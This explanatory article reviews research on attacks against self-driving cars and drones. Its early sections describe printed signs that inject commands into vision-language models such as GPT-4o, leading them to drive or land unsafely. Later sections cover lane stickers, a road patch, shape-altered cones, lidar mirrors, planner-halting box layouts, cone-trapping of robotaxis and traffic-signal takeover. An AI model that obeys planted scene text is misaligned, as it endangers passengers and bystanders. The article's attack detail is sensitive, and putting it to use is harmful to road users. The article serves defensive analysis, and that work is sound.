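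The team also built a small robot car with a similar driving system and parked another robot in front of it, so the correct answer was to stop. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted, with and without the sign. The first three rows are for pictures that the researchers had not used to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
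|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The paper's introduction gives a peak of 95.5% for drone tracking, but the highest rates in its main results are 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, both on the pictures used to design the attack.

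InternVL looks more resistant, and heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* described it that way, but it was also much less reliable to begin with. In the driving test, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs in new scenes because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) also found that models vary widely in their vulnerability to text in images, and concluded that no single defence would suit them all.

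In the robot-car test, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. A system that only checked whether the model had detected the obstacle would have accepted this answer.

Most of these figures measure answers to still pictures. For the robot car, the researchers photographed the scene in different positions and lighting, so the figures are not collision rates. The most complete test of behaviour was a simulated drone landing. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there.

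### How similar are the models in real cars?

The researchers used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, general-purpose models from 2024, without extra training for driving. Their systems also gave the model's answer far more authority than some commercial systems do.

Waymo's cars carry a vision-language model, which the company trained using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data. Waymo considers the model too slow for real-time control, which a faster system handles using cameras, lidar and radar. The model's output, which Waymo describes as "hints", can still change where the car goes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

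A misleading sign would therefore be less likely to send a Waymo car into a pedestrian than the tests on DriveLM suggest, because the faster system detects the pedestrian separately and another layer checks the path. Making the car treat the road ahead as dangerous looks easier, since the model is there to provide that kind of hint. This is an inference from Waymo's descriptions of its system, which the CHAI researchers did not test.

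NVIDIA's software is closer to what they tested. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) says NVIDIA's Alpamayo model receives camera images and a written prompt asking it to reason about the driving and then produce a path. NVIDIA runs Alpamayo alongside separate safety-certified software in its DRIVE AV system. DRIVE AV debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where NVIDIA says a learned system does the main driving and conventional software acts as a guardrail. This doesn't establish that the CLA already uses Alpamayo.

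Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are among the companies developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios. These systems don't necessarily process language, so the CHAI results may not apply to them. But Tesla is adding something closer to language-model reasoning. Electrek (2026) reported in April that Tesla's latest driving software used reasoning only for handling destinations, and that the company planned to extend it to all driving behaviour.

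### Taking no orders from signs

A natural defence is to let text in the scene make the car more cautious but never less cautious. The car could slow down for a sign warning of children, but no sign could permit it to enter an occupied crossing. This would block the most dangerous commands in the CHAI driving tests, and the car wouldn't need to work out who put up the sign.

Writing this rule into the model's prompt would be a weak way to enforce it, because the model does not reliably give the developer's instructions priority over text on a sign. A filter for suspicious English phrases would miss commands in other languages, and CHAI also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Filtering the model's written answers may not be enough either, because a model can have outputs that aren't text. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) includes embeddings, lists of numbers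 that people cannot read, among the outputs of Waymo's vision-language model. The rule is more dependable as a separate check that compares the planned path with the positions of people and objects without reading the text.

Even a perfectly enforced rule would miss text that misinforms the car without giving it an order. The highest success rates in the CHAI simulations came from putting a police department's name on a civilian car, and the sign that diverted the drone only described the roof as safe. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) notes that systems of this kind often treat text around them as fact. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. A car that misidentifies an object may follow all its rules and still do the wrong thing.

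The rule would also do almost nothing to prevent halt attacks, because a false "road closed" sign prompts more caution. Text can slow a machine without containing a command to stop. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines wording that makes a robot's model spend too long reasoning. Waymo's separation of fast control from slower reasoning should limit the damage from such attacks. Computed patterns and projected pedestrians contain no text, so the rule would not apply to them.

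The hardest signs to handle are those meant to make a car less cautious. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) argues that a real "Do Not Enter" sign should override the user's instructions while a misleading sign should not. A fail-safe rule handles "Do Not Enter" easily, but at roadworks a worker may hold up a sign that sends traffic into the oncoming lane. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could obey only members of its household, whereas a car on a public street has no comparable group of trusted people. A car that does not follow commands on signs would have to wait at the roadworks until a remote operator approved the manoeuvre, even when the worker and the sign were both real.

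## Road markings and solid objects that deceive several sensors

A projected pedestrian mainly deceives the camera, so people often propose lidar and radar as a check against roadside attacks. That check depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in ten. Both will miss the same obstacle only once in a hundred times if their misses are unrelated, but they may both miss it almost one time in ten if the misses have the same cause, in which case the second sensor adds very little.

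Researchers recommend sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, more often than they test it. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed, 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without checking that it would stop the attack in question. Only six attacked the fusion stage.

### A false lane at a junction

Extra sensors help little when the attack consists of marks on the road, as in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab. The researchers tested a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. They had previously broken into its Autopilot computer, so they could feed it altered pictures and read out the lanes it detected. They treated the lane-detection network as a black box and refined their markings by trial and error. The finished attack needed no access to the victim's car.

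As with traffic signs, adding a false lane line was easier than hiding a real one. The researchers first tried to hide a line from Tesla's network. This worked on a real road, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, and wondered whether a network so good at finding faint lines would also detect false ones. A few small stickers at a junction then led the car, while it was steering itself, into the oncoming lane.

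The researchers demonstrated this physically but did not report a success rate. The car's radar and ultrasonic sensors cannot detect flat markings, and the researchers concluded that the steering relied on the camera alone.

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. That answer would not apply to a robotaxi with no driver. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post, which noted that Tencent was a Tesla shareholder.

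### The Dirty Road Patch

Even an attentive driver may not have time to take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to push a car out of its lane faster than a person could react. It used a printed patch that looked like dirty road surface and left the real lane lines visible. They wanted the attack to work on a normally marked road because Keen Lab had placed its stickers where there were no lane lines, outside the conditions that lane-centring systems are meant for. They targeted openpilot and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of it.

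Openpilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so at 45 mph one badly wrong camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to fool the software for many frames in a row, and each small turn changes what the camera records next. The researchers therefore simulated the car's movement while designing the pattern.

In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack made the car leave its lane at least 97.5% of the time. It took an average of about 0.9 seconds or less, while the researchers put a driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds. They tested only openpilot, but if Tesla's system were equally vulnerable, the driver's ability to override it would offer little protection. In a full driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

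The researchers also drove a real Toyota Camry, fitted with openpilot, past cardboard boxes at about 28 mph. It hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and none of the ten normal ones. However, the team simulated the attack by injecting false lane readings from the simulation directly into the software, with no patch on the road. They tested printed patches separately, on a miniature road, so no single test covered the whole attack from a real patch to a real collision.

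The Camry test is better evidence about the car's other safety features:

- The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it used the same lane detection as the steering.
- The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never triggered, probably because Toyota had set it to act only when a crash was almost certain. This setting avoids needless braking in normal traffic.

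Filtering the camera picture did not help either. The researchers tried five methods, and the attack still worked at least 99% of the time at settings that did not impair normal driving.

The researchers informed 13 companies developing lane-centring systems. Ten replied and began investigating, according to UC Irvine, where several of them worked. Later studies have tested more of the surrounding system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a simulator that combines real control software with emergency braking, collision warnings and a model of the driver's reactions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) covers simulated drives on roads with misleading appearances, using openpilot and a driving system built on a vision-language model.

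### A cone that camera and lidar both miss

Neither of the lane attacks involved lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for one object that would defeat both sensors at once. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. Changing the shape affects both sensors because it alters the camera's picture and the points where the laser pulses land.

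The researchers used a program to slightly adjust the surfaces of computer models of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, until neither detector reported the object. The finished cone looked a little worn. Random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time, so ordinary damage is unlikely to hide a cone.

The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, which came from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. When the researchers digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded street scenes, both detectors missed them in at least 91% of scenes. Objects designed for one pair of detectors also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time.

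Both driving systems used late fusion with fixed rules. Such rules can resolve conflicts between camera and lidar detections, but they could not recover the cone here because neither sensor had detected anything in the lane.

The physical tests were less complete. Early in the project, the team 3D-printed a rock-like block and drove a lidar-equipped car around it. An older Apollo detector found the block in 1 of 108 scans and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the car, and tested the two sensors together only with a small printed cone on a miniature road. Both detectors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) says the vehicle test covered both sensors, but Cao and colleagues reported it for lidar alone.

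The study's 100% collision rate comes from a simulator, where one version of Apollo drove along a single-lane road at 30 km/h and hit the altered cone in all 100 runs. It stopped for a normal cone every time. The runs differed only in small ways, such as the timing of sensor messages, so they were one situation repeated 100 times. The researchers had also designed the cone for that version's detectors. The result is good evidence that a missed object can lead to a crash without later parts of the system correcting the error, but it doesn't give a crash rate for real cars or for other companies' software.

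By 20 May 2021 the team had told 31 companies about the attack, and 19 had said they were investigating, according to UC Irvine. Smoothing the sensor data, the best defence the researchers tested, cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably design an attack to get past it.

### Would a third sensor help?

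If the vehicle also used radar, the attacker would have to fool a third sensor. Cao and colleagues thought this might make the attack harder but would not rule it out, because an object's shape also affects its radar echoes.

A third sensor also helps only if the software gives it enough weight. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five research systems on recorded drives, disturbing either the camera or the radar data. Disturbing the camera data alone severely degraded the combined output, while disturbing the radar data usually did less damage. The researchers attribute the difference to software that relies heavily on the camera's detailed picture and filters the sparser radar data or gives it less weight. Because the camera disturbances were blurring and lens distortion, the study is better evidence of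 which sensor these systems depend on than of how often a roadside attack would succeed.

A car could also stop for anything solid in the lane, whether or not a detector recognises it. This rule would probably make Cao and colleagues' cone harder to hide, because the cone still reflects laser pulses, though they did not test the idea. But a car that treats every unexplained laser echo as an obstacle is easier for an attacker to halt.

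### Mirrors that mislead lidar

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors to halt a real car in this way. The car, a Kia Soul with a high-resolution lidar, ran Autoware. The attack needed no knowledge of the software, and the mirrors cost about $60.

A lidar calculates distance as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror deflects a pulse onto another object, the echo returns by the same route. The lidar then places the object in the direction of the mirror, at the distance from the car to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. A reflection of the car's own side can therefore appear as an obstacle behind the mirror.

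The car, driven by Autoware at 8 km/h, stopped in every successful attack. The detector labelled the strongest phantom a vehicle with 74% confidence. It labelled a weaker one "unknown", but the software still treated it as an obstacle. In a separate simulation, the car braked so suddenly that the vehicle behind hit it.

Mirrors could also hide a real traffic cone from the lidar. Pulses that would have hit the cone landed on the ground instead, so the car's map of occupied space showed clear road. The researchers reported driving decisions only for the phantom obstacles, so they did not establish whether Autoware would have hit the cone.

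A second sensor could help here, because a mirror that creates a phantom obstacle for the lidar does not create a matching one for the camera. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the car check for such disagreements and slow down until later readings resolve them. But at night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, so the car faces the same dilemma as with projected pedestrians, except that the lidar detects the obstacle and the camera does not.

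*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) checks the lidar data against the physics of reflection, so it doesn't have to choose between sensors. The software looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, then for objects that appear behind them. Since a mirror is opaque, the lidar cannot be detecting such an object directly. The object's echo should also be unusually weak, because the light has bounced off the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light, for example, returns only 81% of the normal echo. If the evidence persists over several scans, the software deletes the suspect points before any detector uses them.

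On nine real recordings of the mirror attack, the software removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points and left 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points untouched. In simulated drives with Autoware, the original mirror attack stopped the unprotected car every time and never stopped the protected one. This is strong evidence that the defence works against one kind of halt attack. It does not cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors or mirrors that hide real objects, and the researchers did not test it in a real car driving itself.

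### What a stored map would catch

Stickers on the road cannot change a car's stored map of lane positions. The map would expose Keen Lab's false lane, because it would show that the stickers led into oncoming traffic. It could also expose the Dirty Road Patch, which makes a straight lane appear to bend.

Deciding how large a mismatch should count as an attack is difficult. Sato and colleagues calculated that a car on a local road leaves its lane after drifting 28.5 centimetres. The check has to react to smaller errors than that, but ignore ordinary errors in lane detection and in the car's estimate of its own position. This is feasible for a robotaxi that knows its position to within a few centimetres, but not for a car relying on ordinary satellite navigation, which can be several metres out. Sato and colleagues also noted that driver-assistance systems generally lacked detailed maps, and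 that Tesla had rejected them as too hard to scale. False lane lines are therefore a greater threat to those systems than to robotaxis that have the maps.

The check works only if the map is independent of what the car is currently detecting. Keen Lab's Tesla built a map as it drove, but took the lanes from its own cameras, so a false lane could enter the map too. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines attacks on maps built this way. A stored map also helps little if the car is wrong about where it is. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes a physical attack on the software that works out a car's position from lidar data. The attack succeeded with three lidar configurations.

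Even a perfect lane map would not reveal Cao and colleagues' cone. Both detectors miss the cone and the map shows an empty lane, so a rule that compares the detected scene with the map would find no mismatch. The same is true of a cone hidden by a mirror. The car also cannot use the map to dismiss a phantom obstacle, because real pedestrians and broken-down cars are not on the map either.

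## Boxes and traffic cones that make cars stop

Wan and colleagues used boxes and parked bicycles to make driverless software stop. In their search for such flaws, they gave the planner the true size, type and position of every object. This ruled out perception errors, so better sensors would not have helped.

### Searching for needless stops

Wan and colleagues assumed that an attacker can only add ordinary things to the street, such as a dumped box, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian on the pavement or another car. Everything the attacker adds must comply with traffic law and stay out of the autonomous vehicle's path.

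A testing program can easily recognise a collision, but it cannot tell from a stationary car alone whether the car had a good reason to stop. The researchers therefore wrote rules that they called planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, limits where nearby objects may be and how they may move, and gives the behaviour that the car should keep up as long as every object stays within those limits. For a car following its lane, the limits are roughly these:

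- every static object is outside the lane;
- every other vehicle is either following behind or irrelevant to the car's path;
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it.

If all these conditions hold, the car should not stop. In the paper's notation, this is *IsSafeToDrive* → ¬*Stop*. The researchers based the limits on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and set them conservatively so that stopping when the conditions hold would be hard to justify.

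Their tool, PlanFuzz, then looks for violations. It is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. PlanFuzz places objects around the car at random, moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position, runs the planner, and measures how close the planner came to stopping. For example, if a planner stops when it has less than 2.11 metres of free width, a layout that leaves 2.3 metres is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.6, even though the car drives on in both. PlanFuzz keeps the layouts that came closest, alters and recombines them, and tries again. The search requires the planner's source code, which a developer has, but an attacker who already knows a layout that works doesn't need the code.

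The researchers tested two planners from Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0, which differ substantially) and one from Autoware. They started from 40 simulated drives covering eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking, and found nine flaws.

| Planner | Driving task | What triggered the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
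| Apollo | Changing lane | A car following behind | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle | Something in front of the parked vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian standing nearby | Permanent stop |
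| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with stop signs | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | A vehicle moving in another lane | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination, the exception being Autoware's emergency stop for a vehicle in another lane. All seven Apollo flaws were in both versions, and the researchers confirmed them in version 6.0, the latest at the time. When they reran the search from situations known to contain the flaws, PlanFuzz found each one again in an average of 46 seconds. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours, so ordinary software testing could easily have missed them.

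Apollo's refusal to use the oncoming lane because of an object off the road is the only one of the nine that looks like a coding error. The other eight come from safety margins or logic that worked as written. For example, at a junction where every approach has a stop sign, drivers go in order of arrival. Apollo listed the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived before it and waited for each to leave. But its test for whether a bicycle was waiting in a lane used a distance greater than the width of a motorway lane, so it also listed bicycles parked off the road, which never left. Apollo had timeouts that should have ended such a wait, but the researchers' arrangement bypassed all of them.

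In a full simulation, Autoware stopped about ten metres short of boxes beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. The researchers then placed a cardboard box and a bin outside a marked lane, 3.5 metres wide, in a car park. A person drove a lidar-equipped Lincoln along the lane, and the researchers ran Autoware on the recorded data. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The car itself didn't stop, since a human was driving, but the test shows that real sensor data can lead the planner to the same decision.

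### How an empty lane counts as blocked

Apollo's lane-following flaw is in how its planner calculates the usable width of a lane. The planner starts with the full width and adds a buffer of 0.4 metres to the near side of each static object. Where a buffer reaches into the lane, the planner subtracts that strip from the usable width. If the remaining width is less than the car's, which Apollo assumes to be 2.11 metres, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

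Take a lane 2.8 metres wide, slightly more than the 2.7 metres that Wan and colleagues give as the minimum for a city, with an object just outside each edge. The remaining width is

2.8 − (2 × 0.4) = 2.0 metres.

This is 11 centimetres too narrow, so on a road with only one lane the car stops permanently. But the actual gap between the objects is 2.8 metres, which leaves 34.5 centimetres on each side of a centred car. Many human drivers would slow down a little and drive through.

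When objects sit at the edges of a lane, Apollo's rule blocks the lane if it is narrower than 2.91 metres. Autoware's buffer was 1.2 metres on each side, which would leave 1.2 metres of a 3.6-metre motorway lane. Autoware's version of the flaw therefore affects many more roads.

Reducing Apollo's buffer to 0.3 metres would leave 2.2 metres in the 2.8-metre lane, and the car would drive on. In a 2.7-metre lane it would leave 2.1 metres, one centimetre too little. A buffer of 0.25 metres would let the car drive on in both lanes.

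The planner uses the same buffer for every static object it passes, so shrinking the buffer would also bring the car closer to objects that no attacker put there. The buffer allows for errors in locating the object, in locating the car itself and in steering. If these errors could add up to 35 centimetres in a bad case, a car that keeps 25 centimetres away from a parked van could scrape it, while one that keeps 40 centimetres away would still miss it. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may already have tuned the buffers for safety, so cutting them could cause collisions.

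They suggest letting the buffer shrink as the car slows down. If the car drifts one degree off course and needs half a second to correct itself, it would move about 12 centimetres sideways at 50 km/h, but only about 2.4 at 10 km/h. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to measure the box's position, though it doesn't remove errors in that measurement. With a rule like this, the boxes would delay the car by a few seconds instead of stranding it. The researchers left the design to later work because the right margin also depends on the vehicle and the road.

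Whatever buffer a car uses, an attacker could still push the boxes into the lane. Human drivers would then have to stop too, and somebody would probably move the boxes or call the police. Boxes that look like roadside litter and affect only driverless cars could stay in place much longer.

### Bins in permitted places

Wan and colleagues also suggested detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Its tool, TrashFuzz, rearranges bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants on a simulated street, placing them only where official street guidelines and waste companies' rules allow.

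TrashFuzz runs Apollo in a simulator and observes what the software detects and how the car drives, so it doesn't need the planner's code. It then scores how close the car came to breaking a traffic law. For a speed limit of 100 km/h, the score is the smallest value of 100 minus the car's speed during the drive, and a negative score means the car broke the limit. TrashFuzz keeps changing the layout to reduce the score for a chosen law.

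TrashFuzz's layouts made Apollo violate 15 of the 24 traffic laws that the researchers could test. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. In others it drove too aggressively, and in one of these, an arrangement of bins overloaded perception and the software read a red light as green. Unlike PlanFuzz, TrashFuzz allows perception errors, so the violations it finds are not all due to excessive caution. The results show that the same everyday objects can be used to make a car stop or crash.

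Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws after a deliberate search for situations in which it would break them, and all the tests were in simulation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a car is to misbehave on a street with bins. To find a layout that works, an attacker would also need a copy of the software or many attempts on a real street. But a detector for suspicious objects would struggle to flag such a layout, because a council could have put every bin in the same place. The layout could also arise without an attacker.

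### Cones in San Francisco and Denver

People have stopped real robotaxis simply by putting traffic cones on them. In July 2023, shortly before a vote on expanding driverless services in San Francisco, a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to place cones on the cars' bonnets. Fortune (2024) reported that the cars stopped. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this kind of protest as obstructing the cameras. If the cones did block the cameras, stopping was sensible, because a car should not keep driving with a blocked view.

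The Denver case has gone on longer. Waymo opened a service there in September 2026, covering about 60 square miles. A bearded man with a ponytail then began trapping its cars and throwing eggs at them. According to a news account of the police report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo vehicle, took orange cones from the boot and placed them around the Waymo to keep it from moving. He threw the eggs from his seat or after getting out, then drove away.

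Waymo counted at least 30 such incidents, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police. Tangermann says seven incidents happened in October alone. The police have photographs and video of the man, and they traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. The Lyft connection suggests a possible motive, but the man was still unidentified in the late-November reports.

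Waymo reported no permanent damage to the egged cars but had to take them out of service for cleaning. Tangermann puts the total cleaning cost for the incidents at about $2,000, while Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, says the company paid "up to $2,000." If that sum covers all 30 incidents, it comes to less than $70 each. It doesn't include fares Waymo lost while the cars were trapped or being washed.

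The district attorney's office declined to charge the man. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman, Matt Jablow, told the Denver Post. The office treated the case as a civil matter, but said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work* repeated that plan on 1 December. Two days later, Stumpf reported that officials were still considering whether the man had committed a crime.

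For a fleet that drives about four million miles a week, 30 short stops are a minor nuisance, and the man had to be there for each one. Boxes that exploit a flaw in the planner could stop one car after another without the attacker present, at least until the company noticed and rerouted its cars. Rerouting would still reduce service, because the cars would no longer use that street.

The Denver cars also had a much better reason to stop than the simulated cars in the PlanFuzz tests. With a Corolla in front and cones on the other sides, a cautious human driver might stay put too. A better planner could pass boxes beside an empty lane, but it could not drive through a parked car. Waymo could let its cars push cones aside, since cones are light and hollow. But a cone may mark a hole or protect a road worker, and Waymo cars had already driven past cones into closed freeway lanes by accident.

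### Getting a trapped car moving

Remote staff can look through a car's cameras and suggest a route, but they can't pick up a cone, and their advice can make matters worse. Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video of a Waymo car that accidentally got stuck beside cones that weren't blocking the road. The car asked for remote help twice, and the help made the problem worse. A roadside crew eventually had to come, and the trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault. Waymo has changed its software a great deal since the paper came out in 2022, but a car surrounded by cones would still need somebody to move them.

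Remote staff can also work with the police during an incident. According to InsideEVs, in July 2026 they disabled a Waymo car whose teenage passengers were firing a gel-pellet gun from it, and told the teenagers that the car was having trouble while officers got into position. This wasn't a roadside attack, and the staff stopped the car instead of getting it moving again. In Denver, the same cooperation would have helped only if officers had arrived before the man drove off.

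Police can clear the road without charging anyone. Motor1 reported that officers in Austin ended a traffic disruption by making a group of people move away from a Waymo car. This works when people stay beside the car, but if someone leaves cones behind, the quickest help may be a passer-by or a passenger willing to move them.

### What the law can punish

Prosecutors have a clearer case when somebody breaks something. In August 2025, San Francisco's district attorney charged a man over several attacks on Waymo cars. The office's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and a fourth count, for damage below $400, that relied on his earlier vandalism convictions.

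A halt attack with cones can leave the car undamaged, so a law that measures harm by damage to the car is a poor deterrent. In Denver, prosecutors may still be able to bring a charge over the eggs, but they would have had even less basis for charging someone who used only the cones. Other offences might fit better, such as obstructing a road, which many places forbid whether or not anything is damaged. Trapping a car with a passenger inside might also count as unlawful detention. The prosecutors' published explanation mentioned only the lack of damage.

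A civil court could also order the man to stay away from Waymo's cars, with penalties if he came back. But the city or Waymo would first have to identify him, and a claim for $2,000 might not cover the legal fees.

Recent legislation has focused on the companies instead. California's SB 1246 lets local authorities penalise an operator whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines go up to $10,000, and stronger duties to support cars on the road begin in 2028 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). Before this law, operators did not have to send help to the scene when a car caused an obstruction, according to Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

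Other governments have taken a similar approach. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis there blocked emergency crews (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress to set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of emergency crews' way (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

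These measures can weaken halt attacks even though they target the operators. In June 2026, the California bill included requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual override systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). If a technician can reach a stranded car in ten minutes, trapping it is less rewarding. A version of the bill summarised by CalMatters also required companies to send the state quarterly data on immobilised cars and obstructions, and the state to publish summary statistics. If the figures separated deliberate obstruction from breakdowns, they would be the first good measure of how common halt attacks are.

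The fines could also make attacks more damaging. If the company is fined even when somebody else has trapped its car, a few cones placed at the right moment could cost it up to $10,000, which is five times the reported cleaning bill in Denver.

### When a stopped car is dangerous

The danger of a needless stop depends on where the car stops. Some engineers treat such stops as a loss of service rather than a safety matter, which is often fair on a quiet city street. Suppose a driver coming up behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road. The driver needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 91 metres from 60 mph. If the stopped car comes into view 50 metres away, the driver can stop in time on the city street but not on the freeway. An attacker who can choose where the car stops can therefore make a collision likely.

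Rear-end collisions with stopped or slowing cars can be fatal. Westword reported three fatal accidents involving Waymo cars, none of which were considered Waymo's fault. In two of them, human drivers hit empty Waymo cars from behind, one in standstill traffic and the other as the car slowed to turn into a car park. Both Waymo cars had ordinary reasons to slow or stop, so the crashes are not evidence about needless stops. A driver behind a needlessly stopped car would face the same danger with less warning, because there might be no queue or turning to explain the stop.

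A stopped car can endanger other people even if nobody hits it. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes may do more harm than one that scrapes a van, and ten minutes is well within California's 30-minute limit.

Passengers may be in danger from whoever stopped the car. In February 2024, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo car that had stopped in traffic in San Francisco's Chinatown, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, setting it on fire (The Washington Times, 2024). The crowd had not used a roadside attack to stop the car, but a car programmed never to drive into people could not leave, and a passenger would have had to climb out into the crowd.

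A human driver in that position might edge forwards or reverse. A company could let remote staff authorise the car to do the same at walking pace when passengers are under threat. But the staff would have to judge from the car's cameras whether anyone was standing too close, and in a case like Denver's, egg on the lens might block their view.

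## Traffic lights that fail or are taken over

Unlike the man in Denver, who had to trap each Waymo car himself, someone who tampers with traffic lights could affect many cars at once, because every vehicle at a junction follows the same signal and a network may connect that signal to others across the city.

If an attacker changes a traffic light itself, the car's camera reads it correctly and human drivers obey it too. This differs from making a car misread a working light, as when an arrangement of bins led Apollo to read a red light as green in simulation. Lidar and the map offer little check, since neither records the light's current colour. An authenticated message from the signal to the car would expose a misreading, but it would repeat the false colour if the attacker controlled the signal.

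Misreading a red light is especially dangerous because the crossing traffic may have a green. A simple piece of hardware makes it hard for an attacker who takes over a signal remotely to give both roads a green at once.

### Taking over a signal

Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014), in *Green Lights Forever*, tested a signal network in Michigan with permission from the road agency that ran it. The agency linked its signals, just under a hundred, by radio instead of cable because they were so spread out. The radio links were unencrypted, and the equipment still used its factory passwords. The researchers could send commands to any junction from a single point on the network, and they changed the lights at a real one.

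The malfunction management unit, a piece of hardware between the signal's controller and its lamps, limits such an attack. It stores the permitted combinations of lights as wiring on a circuit board, so nobody can change them over the network. If the controller calls for conflicting greens or a yellow that is too short, the unit overrides it and switches the junction to a safe state, such as flashing red. An attacker could open the roadside cabinet and remove the unit, but only in view of passing traffic.

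The unit enforces a fail-safe rule that is much better at stopping attacks meant to cause crashes than attacks meant to halt traffic. It allows red in every direction because that combination is safe, so an attacker can still use it to halt traffic. An attacker can also trip the unit on purpose, and a technician then has to visit the junction to reset it. Ghena and colleagues warned that an attacker could therefore disable lights faster than an agency could repair them.

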